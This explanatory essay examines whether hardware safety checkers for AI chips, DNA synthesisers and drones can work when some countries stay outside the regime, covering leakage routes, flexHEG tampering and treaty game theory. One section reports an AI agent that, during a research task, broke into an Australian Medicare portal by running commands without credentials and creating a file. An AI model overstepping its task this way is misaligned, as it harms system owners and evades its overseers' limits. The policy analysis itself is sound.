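# Can Safety Rules Built into Hardware Work When Some Countries Do Not Adopt Them?

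## What certified hardware is and how it can be undermined from abroad

Certified hardware is equipment with a built-in checker that blocks an action until it has verified a mathematical proof, or a signed certificate, that the action satisfies a stated safety rule. A proof-checking device of this kind might be a computer chip, a robot, a drone or a laboratory machine. Some AI safety researchers want governments to require such checkers in every machine that could do grave harm. The laws or agreements imposing this requirement would form a certified-hardware regime, under which companies could make, sell or use certain devices only if the devices contained an approved checker.

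Governments make law for their own territory, and some would probably adopt the requirement late or never. States that enforce it on their territory are participating states, and all others are non-participating. A rule that only some states enforce is open to jurisdictional leakage, which means that it loses effect because goods, activity or harm cross the border between the two groups. No certified-hardware regime exists, so nobody could have observed how severe the leakage would be.

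### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research set out an ambitious form of the idea. They observe that a computation endangers people only when it leads to a harmful action in the world, and they doubt that training can make a very capable AI system reliably safe. They would therefore put safeguards into the machines that such a system, or a person using it, would need to do damage.

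The central concept is the provable contract, which is secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification (a rule written in mathematical language) before a physical action takes place. Provably compliant hardware is any device whose operation is governed by a provable contract. A provably compliant GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs most large AI models, would run only software that carries a proof of its own compliance. Computer scientists call such software proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s for much more modest uses.

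Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the scheme with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and spreads the virus by drone. Provable contracts would check the attackers at each stage. Data-centre GPUs would not run the design program without a safety certificate, and chip factories would not sell GPUs that lacked this check. Neither the DNA synthesiser, a machine that assembles DNA to order, nor the drone would start without a proof of safety. If one checker is faulty, a later one may still stop the attack, but a country outside the regime could lack all of them.

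The proposal depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A checker tests every step, so its work grows only in proportion to the proof's length. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a working verifier of just 300 lines of code. The number of candidate strings that a search faces, however, grows exponentially with length. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are about a million strings of length 20 and about a trillion of length 40, so doubling the length doubles the checker's work but squares the number of candidates. In his talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark compared this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. An untrusted AI system can do the searching, and people need to trust only the checker and the rule.

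Writing the rule may be the harder part. A checker establishes that an action satisfies the rule as written. For a DNA synthesiser, the rule would have to define mathematically which products endanger people. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that researchers do not yet know how to formalise "Don't harm humans". They recommend starting with properties that are easier to specify, for instance that nobody can enter a computer system without valid credentials.

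Tegmark and Omohundro say little about national borders. They write that "there must be global industry standards" for checking proofs, and they envisage a mandate on every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware, but they do not discuss what should happen if some states refuse. Their model is the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies demonstrate a drug's safety before selling it, but that agency is a national regulator. Some of their stronger claims also assume universal adoption. For example, they argue that malicious users could not misuse a freely downloadable AI model in ways that violate the specifications of the hardware it must run on, which is true only if there is no other hardware to run it on. They liken the guarantee to a law of physics, but a provable contract applies only inside the devices that contain one.

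### FlexHEGs: a related design for AI chips

The most developed related design is narrower and covers AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of three reports for the British research funder ARIA, proposes a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second chip, called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass in both directions. It can then sign a claim about the AI chip's work, for example that a company trained a model with less than a stated amount of computation, without revealing the model. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the signing keys. In a stricter version, it also destroys the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

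A flexHEG can be set up only to verify compliance, in which case the owner can still break a rule but cannot produce valid evidence of having kept it. It can also be set up to enforce a set of rules by blocking computations that violate them. Depending on the configuration, either the chip's owner or a group of states could change those rules, and the processor could stop the chip if the owner failed to install an update about every three months.

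This approach relies less on mathematics than Tegmark and Omohundro's does. Most of the suggested rules concern things a processor can measure, such as the amount of computation or the chip's rough location, and require no proof that a program is harmless. However, a flexHEG has no information about how people use a result. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, which looks the same on the chip whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. On this view, new hardware is necessary because software alternatives are too expensive. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without disclosing the data behind it, remain "egregiously expensive" for AI work, according to *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the think tank Institute for Progress.

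Even if the chip industry were willing, switching to chips with the mechanism built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, based on estimates in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). The report allows 1 to 4 years to build the mechanism into all leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips cease to be useful for the most advanced AI development. A changeover that began in April 2025, when the report came out, would therefore end in about 2029 at the earliest. The report's target for large-scale deployment is 2027, so it also examines parts that engineers could fit to existing chips.

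No government requires either design. Petrie and colleagues had hoped that American export rules would create early demand, particularly the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which set security conditions for some data centres abroad. The US government formally withdrew the framework in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The closest thing to a mandate is the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require exporters to secure advanced chips against smuggling. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 whose definition of a "chip security mechanism" includes periodic on-site audits, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). An exporter might therefore comply without any new circuit in the chip, let alone a proof checker. Congress was still only considering location trackers for chips on 3 December 2026,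 according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

### Four routes of leakage

The most obvious way around certification is to import uncertified devices. A laboratory in a participating state, for example, might buy a DNA synthesiser without a checker from a foreign maker. For AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider secret manufacture and the stockpiling of legal chips that lack the mechanism. They point out that such chips would matter for most real policy aims, which need some assurance that everyone relevant is following the rule, but not if the aim were only to bind particular companies using particular machines. Border checks would miss uncertified chips already in the country when the law took effect. For those, Aarne and Petrie suggest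 a census and, where possible, refitting.

Controlled devices or parts can also be diverted, meaning that they reach a user or country for which nobody authorised them. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes shell companies in countries such as Malaysia that receive legally imported GPUs, relabel them and ship them to China. A diverted flexHEG chip would still contain its guarantee processor, but its new owner could tamper with the enclosure in private. Aarne and Petrie concede that, at least at first, the enclosure could not be considered perfectly tamper-proof against an attacker with unrestricted access. An attacker would need many compromised chips to train a large model in breach of the rules, but might need only one to extract a finished model from the protected system. A thief could also divert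 AI chips from the factory before the guarantee processor is added, which is partly why Petrie and Aarne favour putting both on the same piece of silicon.

Companies can move their computing abroad without moving any devices. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a loophole through which Chinese AI developers rented computing power on restricted American chips in data centres outside China. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department responded by requiring a licence for advanced chips destined for any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement can apply even to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Under a certified-hardware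 regime, a company from a participating state could similarly rent uncertified machines elsewhere to avoid the checker at home. The American rule applies abroad because it covers American technology, so a participating state that supplied none of the hardware would have to rely on its power over the customer.

Finally, harm done abroad can reach a participating state through networks, goods or organisms. A virus made on an uncertified synthesiser in one country could arrive in another in the body of a traveller, and a cyberattack could arrive over the internet. The participating state may suffer the damage even if there have been no illegal imports and none of its residents has broken the law.

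### Outsiders, cheats and weak enforcers

A foreign government can have one of three relationships to the regime. The first is that it never joined. Its factories can then make uncertified devices openly, and foreign inspectors have no right to enter them. Other states can restrict trade with it or offer it something in return for joining, but they cannot accuse it of a violation, because it never promised to comply.

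A member that cheats has accepted the rule and evades it in secret. Aarne and Petrie regard participating states as the main attackers against whom designers must defend a flexHEG system, since these states would know how the oversight works. They propose closely examining about one finished device in a thousand. If a share p of devices is examined and n devices are compromised, the chance of examining at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the proposed rate, this chance is 63 per cent for 1,000 compromised devices, about 10 per cent for 100 and 0.1 per cent for one, so sampling protects far better against mass cheating than against the theft of one model. Aarne and Petrie also propose guarded factories, registers of chips and the work of intelligence agencies. Nearly all of these defences require a member that has let inspectors in, and only the intelligence work can be used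 against an outsider.

The third case is a member that intends to comply but cannot. It may have too few customs officers, or no laboratory able to tell a genuine checker from a fake. Rich states have this problem too. Transformer attributes much of the American difficulty in stopping chip smuggling to the very limited resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls. Money and training might help a weak enforcer but would be wasted on a state that cheats, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside because a government that tolerates smuggling can always claim to be short of staff. A state can also move from one category to another. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a member able to make its own chips could gradually leave by resuming production of chips without the mechanism.

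### Where evidence can come from

Evidence on how such a regime would fare has to come from related subjects, and none of it concerns a machine that must check a proof before it acts. Threat analysis can trace which attacks a checker would interrupt, and game theory can work out when states would benefit from joining, given assumptions about what they want. Laboratory experiments test similar incentives, but on people playing for small sums rather than on governments. Cold War export controls, diamond certification and the treaty that protects the ozone layer provide cases of states that joined, cheated or stayed out, while measurements of illegal emissions and diverted AI chips give some idea of how much a rule missed. The history of product and security standards bears on whether a large market can spread its rules to countries that never agreed to them. These cases differ from certified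 hardware in ways that matter. A diamond's certificate is a separate document that a dealer can forge or swap, whereas a provable contract would sit inside the device. Distant instruments can detect ozone-destroying gases in the atmosphere, but an uncertified chip leaves no such trace.

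## Which harms a domestic mandate stops when uncertified hardware operates abroad

How much a country benefits from requiring certified hardware on its own territory depends largely on where a machine has to be to do harm in that country. A factory robot can injure only people near it, so a robot without a checker endangers nobody in the next country. A data centre, however, can be used to attack a computer on the other side of the world. Drones, synthetic DNA and some other goods fall between these extremes because they have to cross a border physically, which gives customs officers some chance of stopping them.

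### Harms by location

A domestic mandate works best against harms that require a machine on the spot, such as an industrial robot or the controller that operates switches on an electricity grid. The owner, the site and the importer are all within the government's reach, and border checks can keep out new machines that lack a checker. The main gap is older machines already in use. The mandate also gives some protection against attackers abroad, because the machine that would do the damage is at home. If a foreign AI system took over an electricity company's office computers and sent the grid controller a command that would cause a blackout, a certified controller would reject it, provided its rule covered that command. Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, and GPUs and chip factories afterwards. They choose this order because of the scale of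 the danger, but it also suits a country acting alone, which controls its own laboratories but not the world's chips.

Drones and synthetic DNA cross borders as physical goods. An inspector could turn back a drone that has no approved checker, but small drones are easy to hide, and the owner might remove the checker later. Aarne and Petrie list as an open question how to build a guarantee processor into a military system so that its owner could not easily swap it for an unrestricted chip if war broke out. DNA is harder to inspect because a customs officer cannot tell which sequence is in a tube by looking at it. A government would have to rely mostly on legal obligations on sellers and buyers.

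AI hardware in a foreign data centre can be used to attack domestic computers over a network, so checking devices at the border does not stop such attacks. A government can still forbid its residents to rent uncertified machines abroad and block services it has identified as harmful.

A domestic mandate can prevent some pathogen releases at home. But a pathogen spreads by itself once released, so inspecting machines will not stop travellers infected abroad from bringing it in. Health controls may delay an outbreak that begins abroad.

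One attack can involve hardware in several places. If the terrorists in Tegmark and Omohundro's example designed their virus and had its DNA made abroad, a country acting alone would lose the checks on both steps. It would keep the check on the drone, but a contagious virus can spread without a drone.

### A model of leakage

A simple model separates the effects of a mandate at home from those of activity abroad. It is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from no published study. Let H be the yearly harm that a country suffers from activity on hardware within its borders. A mandate stops a share e of that activity. A share d of the stopped activity moves abroad, and a share r of the harm from this relocated activity still reaches the country. The mandate therefore removes eH, but relocation brings back eH × d × r, so the net reduction is:

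eH − eHdr = eH(1 − dr)

The mandate does not change the amount of harm that already came from abroad. The table applies the formula to two hazards that each cause 100 units of harm a year before the mandate.

| | Purely local hazard | Networked hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from hardware at home (H) | 100 | 60 |
| Harm already coming from abroad | 0 | 40 |
| Share stopped at home (e) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
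| Share of stopped activity that moves abroad (d) | any value | 0.5 |
| Share of relocated harm that returns (r) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Home harm that the mandate misses | 10 | 6 |
| Harm that returns after relocation | 0 | 21.6 |
| Total harm remaining | 10 | 67.6 |

The same checkers, equally effective at home, remove 90 per cent of the local harm but only about a third of the networked harm. The 40 units that were already coming from abroad account for more of this difference than relocation does. A perfect checker (e = 1) would lower the networked total only to 64. Better defences at the receiving end would lower it much further: if they halved the share of all foreign harm that got through, r would fall to 0.4 and the existing 40 units to 20, leaving a total of 36.8.

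The value of d depends heavily on motive. A careless company has little reason to move abroad just because a checker prevented an accident, whereas someone who intends harm has a strong reason to look for a machine without one. Similarly, Aarne and Petrie expect that putting enforcement chips only in selected data centres would add little to verification, because a developer willing to break the rules openly would also be willing to move its work to ordinary chips.

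The model assumes that harm is proportional to activity, and that activity is no more dangerous after it moves abroad. If supervision abroad were much weaker, r could exceed 1, and the mandate would increase the harm at home whenever dr was greater than 1. Harm is also not proportional to activity for a hazard such as a pandemic, where a single event may cause most of the damage.

### The breach of an Australian government portal

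In June 2026 an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that the agent used an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating.

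Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from another health agency and turned to Medicare's statistics portal. There it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and Australian officials rated the impact as low.

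Reports of the breach do not give the location of the computers that ran the agent. If those computers were outside Australia, as seems likely for an American company's internal test, an Australian rule about Australian chips would not have applied to them. In that case, the breach is an example of harm that already comes from abroad, like the 40 units in the model. It provides no evidence about relocation, since nobody had moved the agent to escape an Australian rule.

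Certified chips at OpenAI might not have prevented the breach either. A guarantee processor can measure a computation but not its purpose, and most of this agent's work was ordinary research. Proving in advance that an agent will never break into a computer might require accounting for the flaws of every server it could contact. A check would have been easier on the Australian server, where the rule could be the simple one about valid credentials that Tegmark and Omohundro recommend as a starting point. Proving that a real public website satisfies this rule takes far more work than stating it. But Australia could require the proof without another country's consent, and the protection would apply wherever the attacker was.

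The incident also suggests that a country may not know how much harm reaches it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email the Australian agency until 10 September, 83 days after the event. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might not have discovered the breach without that email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents acted in unintended ways. An estimate of r based on the attacks that victims notice would therefore probably be too low.

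Australia responded by seeking more influence over foreign developers. On 10 November the government said it would make AI companies report such behaviour immediately and open their models to evaluation, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The announcement went further than the review behind it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review recommended that officials consider reporting duties, but set neither a rule nor a start date. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, wanted companies to be required to follow Australian rules in order to operate there, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). That might work with OpenAI, which wants Australian business,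 but not with an anonymous attacker. In September, Australia and more than 20 other countries also backed a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of the most advanced AI models.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. This makes it very easy to move its use abroad. A user whose certified chip blocks a program can rent an uncertified machine in another country and run a copy there. A participating state can still govern the model's use on local hardware, but it cannot control copies running abroad, and nobody can recall the weights after publication.

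Hardware offers more protection for models that developers keep private. Aarne and Petrie suggest that flexHEGs could refuse to send a powerful model's weights to any unapproved device. An attacker with a few ordinary chips would then have no powerful model to run on them. A developer inside the regime removes that protection by publishing the weights, and developers in non-participating states were never bound by the restriction. Participating states could forbid their own companies to publish weights, but the best open-weight model from elsewhere would still be available to everyone.

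The value of governing only the most advanced models therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind them. If the lag is six months, a dangerous ability that first appears in a model on certified chips would be available on uncertified ones six months later, so the mandate would give defenders that long to prepare. That may be enough time to fix a known software flaw, but it is a short time to develop and distribute a vaccine. An average lag across many tests could also mislead, since an open-weight model might be far behind in mathematics but only slightly behind in the skill an attacker needs.

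### Gene-synthesis screening

Many DNA suppliers already run roughly the same check that a certified synthesiser would. Before filling an order, they compare the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and they investigate the customer if something looks dangerous. Gammack, an executive at one supplier, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that this screening depends largely on companies' goodwill. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win business from one that does not.

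Estimates of screening coverage differ depending on whether they measure capacity or count suppliers. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen, estimated in 2017 that they accounted for 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. Both could be true if a few large companies make most of the DNA. The 80 per cent figure is old and comes from the industry itself, and some suppliers may screen without advertising it.

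Even the countries that have taken up the issue have large gaps in their rules:

- In the United States, the newest federal policy covers federally funded science, and it would take an act of Congress to cover everyone else, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit. Gammack describes a federal bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, that would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and a similar bill in California.
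- For the European Union, RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions attached to EU research funding and procurement, and mandatory regulation across the bloc.
- The United Kingdom and New Zealand have parallel initiatives, which Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, examines alongside the American and European ones.
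- Many suppliers elsewhere, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit legal duty to screen. Zakaria and colleagues attribute this often to governments not having considered the subject, rather than to active opposition.

If neglect is the usual reason governments don't require screening, some might adopt a workable rule if offered one, though their interest may be limited. Van der Kley (2026) argues in *Voluntary Weapons Control* that states have had little reason to regulate technologies that could help make biological weapons, because such weapons have traditionally been ineffective on the battlefield. Some of the pressure for regulation comes from industry instead. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory.

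Rules for suppliers do not automatically cover synthesis machines that laboratories buy for their own use. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies* reports that an earlier American framework also placed duties on the makers of these machines, including sequence screening from October 2026, while a Californian law did not mention them. Aarne and Petrie suggest building a flexHEG into the synthesiser to block known sequences from extremely dangerous pathogens. This would make the check more like certified hardware, but it would recognise listed sequences rather than prove that a product was safe.

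The benefit of partial coverage again depends on whether the harm is accidental or deliberate. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance per year of accidentally releasing a dangerous pathogen. The chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. If perfect checks prevented accidents at eight of them, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent, a large gain for every country the pathogen might reach. But a determined attacker who could choose freely among the ten would use one of the other two. Similarly, screening 80 per cent of the world's DNA capacity might not prevent 80 per cent of deliberate misuse. Hopkins thinks that American market-access requirements could give foreign suppliers an economic incentive to screen, but a supplier with no American customers would have little commercial reason to comply.

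### Global assurance or control of the frontier

Aarne and Petrie think that most policy goals need worldwide assurance, but also that a regime could govern the most powerful models even if malicious groups had small amounts of unregistered computing power. These positions are compatible if only actors with enough chips to train such a model must follow the rules. That might include a foreign government with a data centre, but not the owners of a few thousand scattered gaming chips.

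Critics of rules based on computing power object that, as algorithms improve, it takes fewer chips to reach a given level of ability. Aarne and Petrie answer that the same advances make the largest systems more capable too, so whoever has the most computing power stays ahead and can use the lead to develop countermeasures. On this view, a regime has to govern the most advanced models of the day but need not enforce a fixed limit forever. But an attacker who is behind needs only one ability that the defenders have not yet prepared for.

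For each harm, the important figure is the smallest amount of uncertified hardware that can cause it. Training one of the most advanced AI models takes a great many chips, so a policy meant to control how companies and governments train such models can reasonably tolerate small amounts of uncertified hardware. Assurance must still cover every company and government in the world able to train them, because a dangerous model trained in one country could cause harm in others. How well inspectors could find a hidden data centre and how well non-participating states could make their own chips are separate questions.

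Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer chips, partly because they expect protected weights to keep powerful models away from malicious users. That argument is much weaker once a sufficiently dangerous open-weight model exists. They acknowledge that even small amounts of computing power might pose a serious threat. In that case they would rely on intelligence agencies and the police, since recalling the consumer chips already sold would be impractical.

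Neither position matters much for factory robots and grid controllers, because a country can certify its own machines whatever others do. Drones are an intermediate case, because a few uncertified ones abroad are tolerable if border controls can keep them out, but not if an enemy can launch them from just across the border. Global assurance matters most for pathogens, where small uncertified capacity is hardest to tolerate because one synthesiser in a non-participating state could be enough to start an epidemic.

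## Game theory: why states stay out and when enough members bring in the rest

A state that requires certified hardware bears the whole cost but shares part of the benefit with others. If it puts checkers in its DNA synthesisers, people in neighbouring countries face a lower risk of an epidemic even if their own governments do nothing. Each of those governments may then prefer to leave the expense to somebody else, which economists call free-riding. There is a great deal of opportunity for free-riding with pathogens and networked AI, but little with factory robots, because a country that certifies its own robots keeps nearly all of the benefit.

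If all governments reason this way, they can all end up worse off than if they had all certified. The two-player version is the prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both contributed. People within a country can escape the dilemma by signing a contract that a court will enforce, but no court can compel a sovereign state to join a treaty or stay in one. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

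### The two stability conditions

The conditions come from research on cartels. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) studied an industry in which some firms form a cartel and restrict output to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same price without restricting their output, so they earn more than the members.

Let M(k) be the payoff of each member when an agreement has k members, and O(k) the payoff of each outsider. The agreement is stable if it meets both of these conditions:

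- **Internal stability:** M(k) ≥ O(k − 1), so no member gains by leaving.
- **External stability:** O(k) ≥ M(k + 1), so no outsider gains by joining.

A cartel can hold together even though outsiders earn more than members. When a firm leaves, the cartel raises the price by less, and the departing firm can lose more from the lower price than it gains from selling more. d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of identical firms, at least one size of cartel is always stable, though it may be small. In their worked example, the only stable cartel has three members, however many more firms are in the industry.

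Economists then applied the same conditions to environmental treaties. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, also required that an agreement be profitable, meaning that its members do better than with no agreement. They found that such coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded from two different models that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

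### An example with 100 states

This example applies the conditions to certified hardware, with invented numbers. There are 100 identical states. A state that certifies its hardware pays 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state that certified alone would lose 2.5, so it does not certify, even though certifying would bring the world a total benefit of 100.

Now let k states form an agreement and do whatever is best for the members as a group. Each certification is worth k to the group and costs 3.5, so the members certify only if there are at least four of them. Each member then gets k − 3.5, and each outsider gets k. The stable size follows in four steps:

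1. Three members would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 by certifying, so they do not, and everybody gets 0. If a fourth state joins, all four certify and each gets 0.5. The fourth state therefore gains by joining.
2. If one of the four leaves, the remaining three stop certifying and the state that left gets 0. It does better to stay.
3. An outsider gets 4 when there are four members. As a fifth member it would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, so it stays out.
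4. In any agreement with more than four members, a state that leaves saves its cost of 3.5 and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own certification, because the others carry on. It gains 2.5, so the agreement shrinks until it has four members.

The four members gain 0.5 each and the 96 outsiders gain 4 each, eight times as much, for a total of 386. If all 100 states certified, each would gain 96.5, for a total of 9,650, so the stable agreement achieves 4 per cent of the possible gain. Having no agreement is also stable, in a trivial sense, because the first state to join would change nothing.

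### Why large agreements may add little

A treaty can have many signatories without having overcome free-riding. In *The economics of international agreements*, a study for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, Barrett (1995) models how states choose how much pollution to cut. Each state's net benefit is wQ − cq²/2, where Q is the world's total reduction, q is the state's own, and w and c are constants that set the size of the benefit and the cost. With ten countries, the stable agreement has three members and raises the world's net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200. If all ten took part, it would be 200,000. Membership stays at three because the remaining members cut less when one leaves, and this punishment is too weak to hold a larger group together.

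When Barrett tried other cost and benefit functions, the number of signatories ranged from none to all. But where many countries shared the problem, most signed only if full cooperation would have been only slightly better than no cooperation. One country's departure from a large group does the others little harm, so it is in their interest to punish it only lightly. In an earlier version of their paper, Carraro and Siniscalco (1991) similarly found large stable coalitions where countries did little damage to one another.

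The example with 100 states shows the same pattern if the cost of certification rises from 3.5 to 98.5. Members now certify only if there are at least 99 of them. An agreement with 99 members is stable, because any departure would end it. It achieves nearly all of the possible gain, but the possible gain has fallen from 9,650 to 150.

A treaty can also attract members by requiring very little of them. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that every country with a stake in a problem may sign an agreement and still contribute too little, because the negotiators set the obligations low enough for everyone to accept. A hardware treaty could reach nearly universal membership if it required only the checks that manufacturers already carry out.

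### Adding a trade penalty

A penalty on outsiders changes the result. Suppose that each member of the agreement restricts its trade with outsiders, which costs each outsider 0.05 per member, and assume for now that this costs the members nothing. When there are k members, an outsider gets k − 0.05k. If it joins, it gets (k + 1) − 3.5, or k − 2.5. Joining is better when:

k − 2.5 > k − 0.05k, which means k > 50

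| Members already in the agreement | Outsider's payoff without a penalty | Outsider's payoff with the penalty | Payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 25 | 23.75 | 22.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 75 | 75 | 71.25 | 72.5 |
| 99 | 99 | 94.05 | 96.5 |

The participation threshold is 50 members. Once there are 51, each state still outside does better by joining. Each new member increases the penalty on those that remain outside, so states keep joining until all 100 are in and none bears the penalty. Below the threshold, a large agreement loses members. In an agreement of 40, for example, each member gets 36.5 but could get 37.05 by leaving. The gain from leaving grows as others leave, so membership falls back to four.

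The threshold is 2.5 divided by the penalty per member. Doubling the penalty from 0.05 to 0.1 lowers the threshold to 25. Halving it from 0.05 to 0.025 raises the threshold to 100, so the remaining states never want to join. Cheaper checkers also lower the threshold. If certification cost 2 instead of 3.5, the original penalty would bring in the rest once there were more than 20 members.

Barrett developed the theory of such penalties in *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997). As he explains in the 1999 article, sanctions can turn the decision to join into a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose, as with driving on the left or the right. Members must still pay for something that benefits everyone, so the underlying problem remains a prisoners' dilemma, but a state no longer gains by staying out when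 most others are in. Barrett (2003), in *Environment and Statecraft*, builds a general theory of treaties on this idea, arguing that a treaty has to change states' incentives and not just tell them what to do. Even with sanctions, states may coordinate on staying out. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude from a simple model that linking trade to a shared benefit produces a coordination game "at best".

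### Minimum-participation clauses

Many treaties take effect only after a stated number of countries have ratified them. Such a minimum-participation clause can reduce free-riding and help countries coordinate.

If the agreement in the example without a penalty applies only while it has at least 60 members, each of 60 members gets 56.5, and a member that leaves gets nothing because the agreement lapses. All 60 therefore stay, and the total gain is 5,790. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environment*, model how states choose such a minimum and find that states tempted to free-ride may still agree to be bound by one. In their model, the minimum holds together a coalition of some, but not all, states.

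The weakness is that the members may not enforce the clause. If one of the 60 left, the other 59 could get 55.5 each by carrying on and would get nothing if they let the agreement lapse, so they would have good reason to amend the clause. A state that expects this will leave.

A clause combined with the trade penalty is more reliable. If both the agreement and the penalty take effect once 60 states have ratified, a state deciding whether to ratify faces three possibilities. If fewer than 59 others ratify, nothing takes effect and the state loses nothing by ratifying. If exactly 59 others ratify, its ratification brings the agreement into force and it gets 56.5 instead of 0. If 60 or more others ratify, the penalty already makes joining the better choice. Ratifying is therefore never worse than refusing, and the clause removes the risk of being one of a few members who bear the burden for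 everyone else. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, likewise treats these clauses as a remedy for uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate.

### Why threats must be credible

The example assumed that penalising outsiders was free. Usually it is not. A ban on selling chips to a country also deprives the seller of revenue. Suppose each member loses 0.02 for every outsider it penalises. A state that joins must then help to penalise the other 99 − k outsiders, and it gains by joining only when:

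k − 2.5 − 0.02(99 − k) > k − 0.05k, which means k > 64

Besides the higher threshold, another difficulty is that each remaining member could save money by dropping the penalty once a state has left. If the state expects them to do so, the threat will not deter it from leaving. In the 1999 article, Barrett notes that larger offences call for heavier punishments, which are usually more expensive to carry out and therefore less credible.

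He thinks trade restrictions were credible in the ozone treaty mainly because they also stopped leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) observe in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that leakage makes free-riding more attractive. But it can also give members a selfish reason to restrict trade. Similarly, a ban on importing uncertified drones should be credible because a participating state would want to keep them out anyway. A threat to stop buying an outsider's cars would be harder to believe.

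Some theorists are more optimistic about large agreements. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) contrasts the view that only small coalitions are stable with the view that all countries can form a "grand stable coalition". In the 100-state example, full participation would be stable without any trade penalty if everyone stopped certifying when one state left, since leaving would reduce that state's payoff from 96.5 to 0. But the other 99 would each have to give up 95.5 to punish it. Barrett objects that some of the optimistic models rely on such punishments, which no state would want to carry out.

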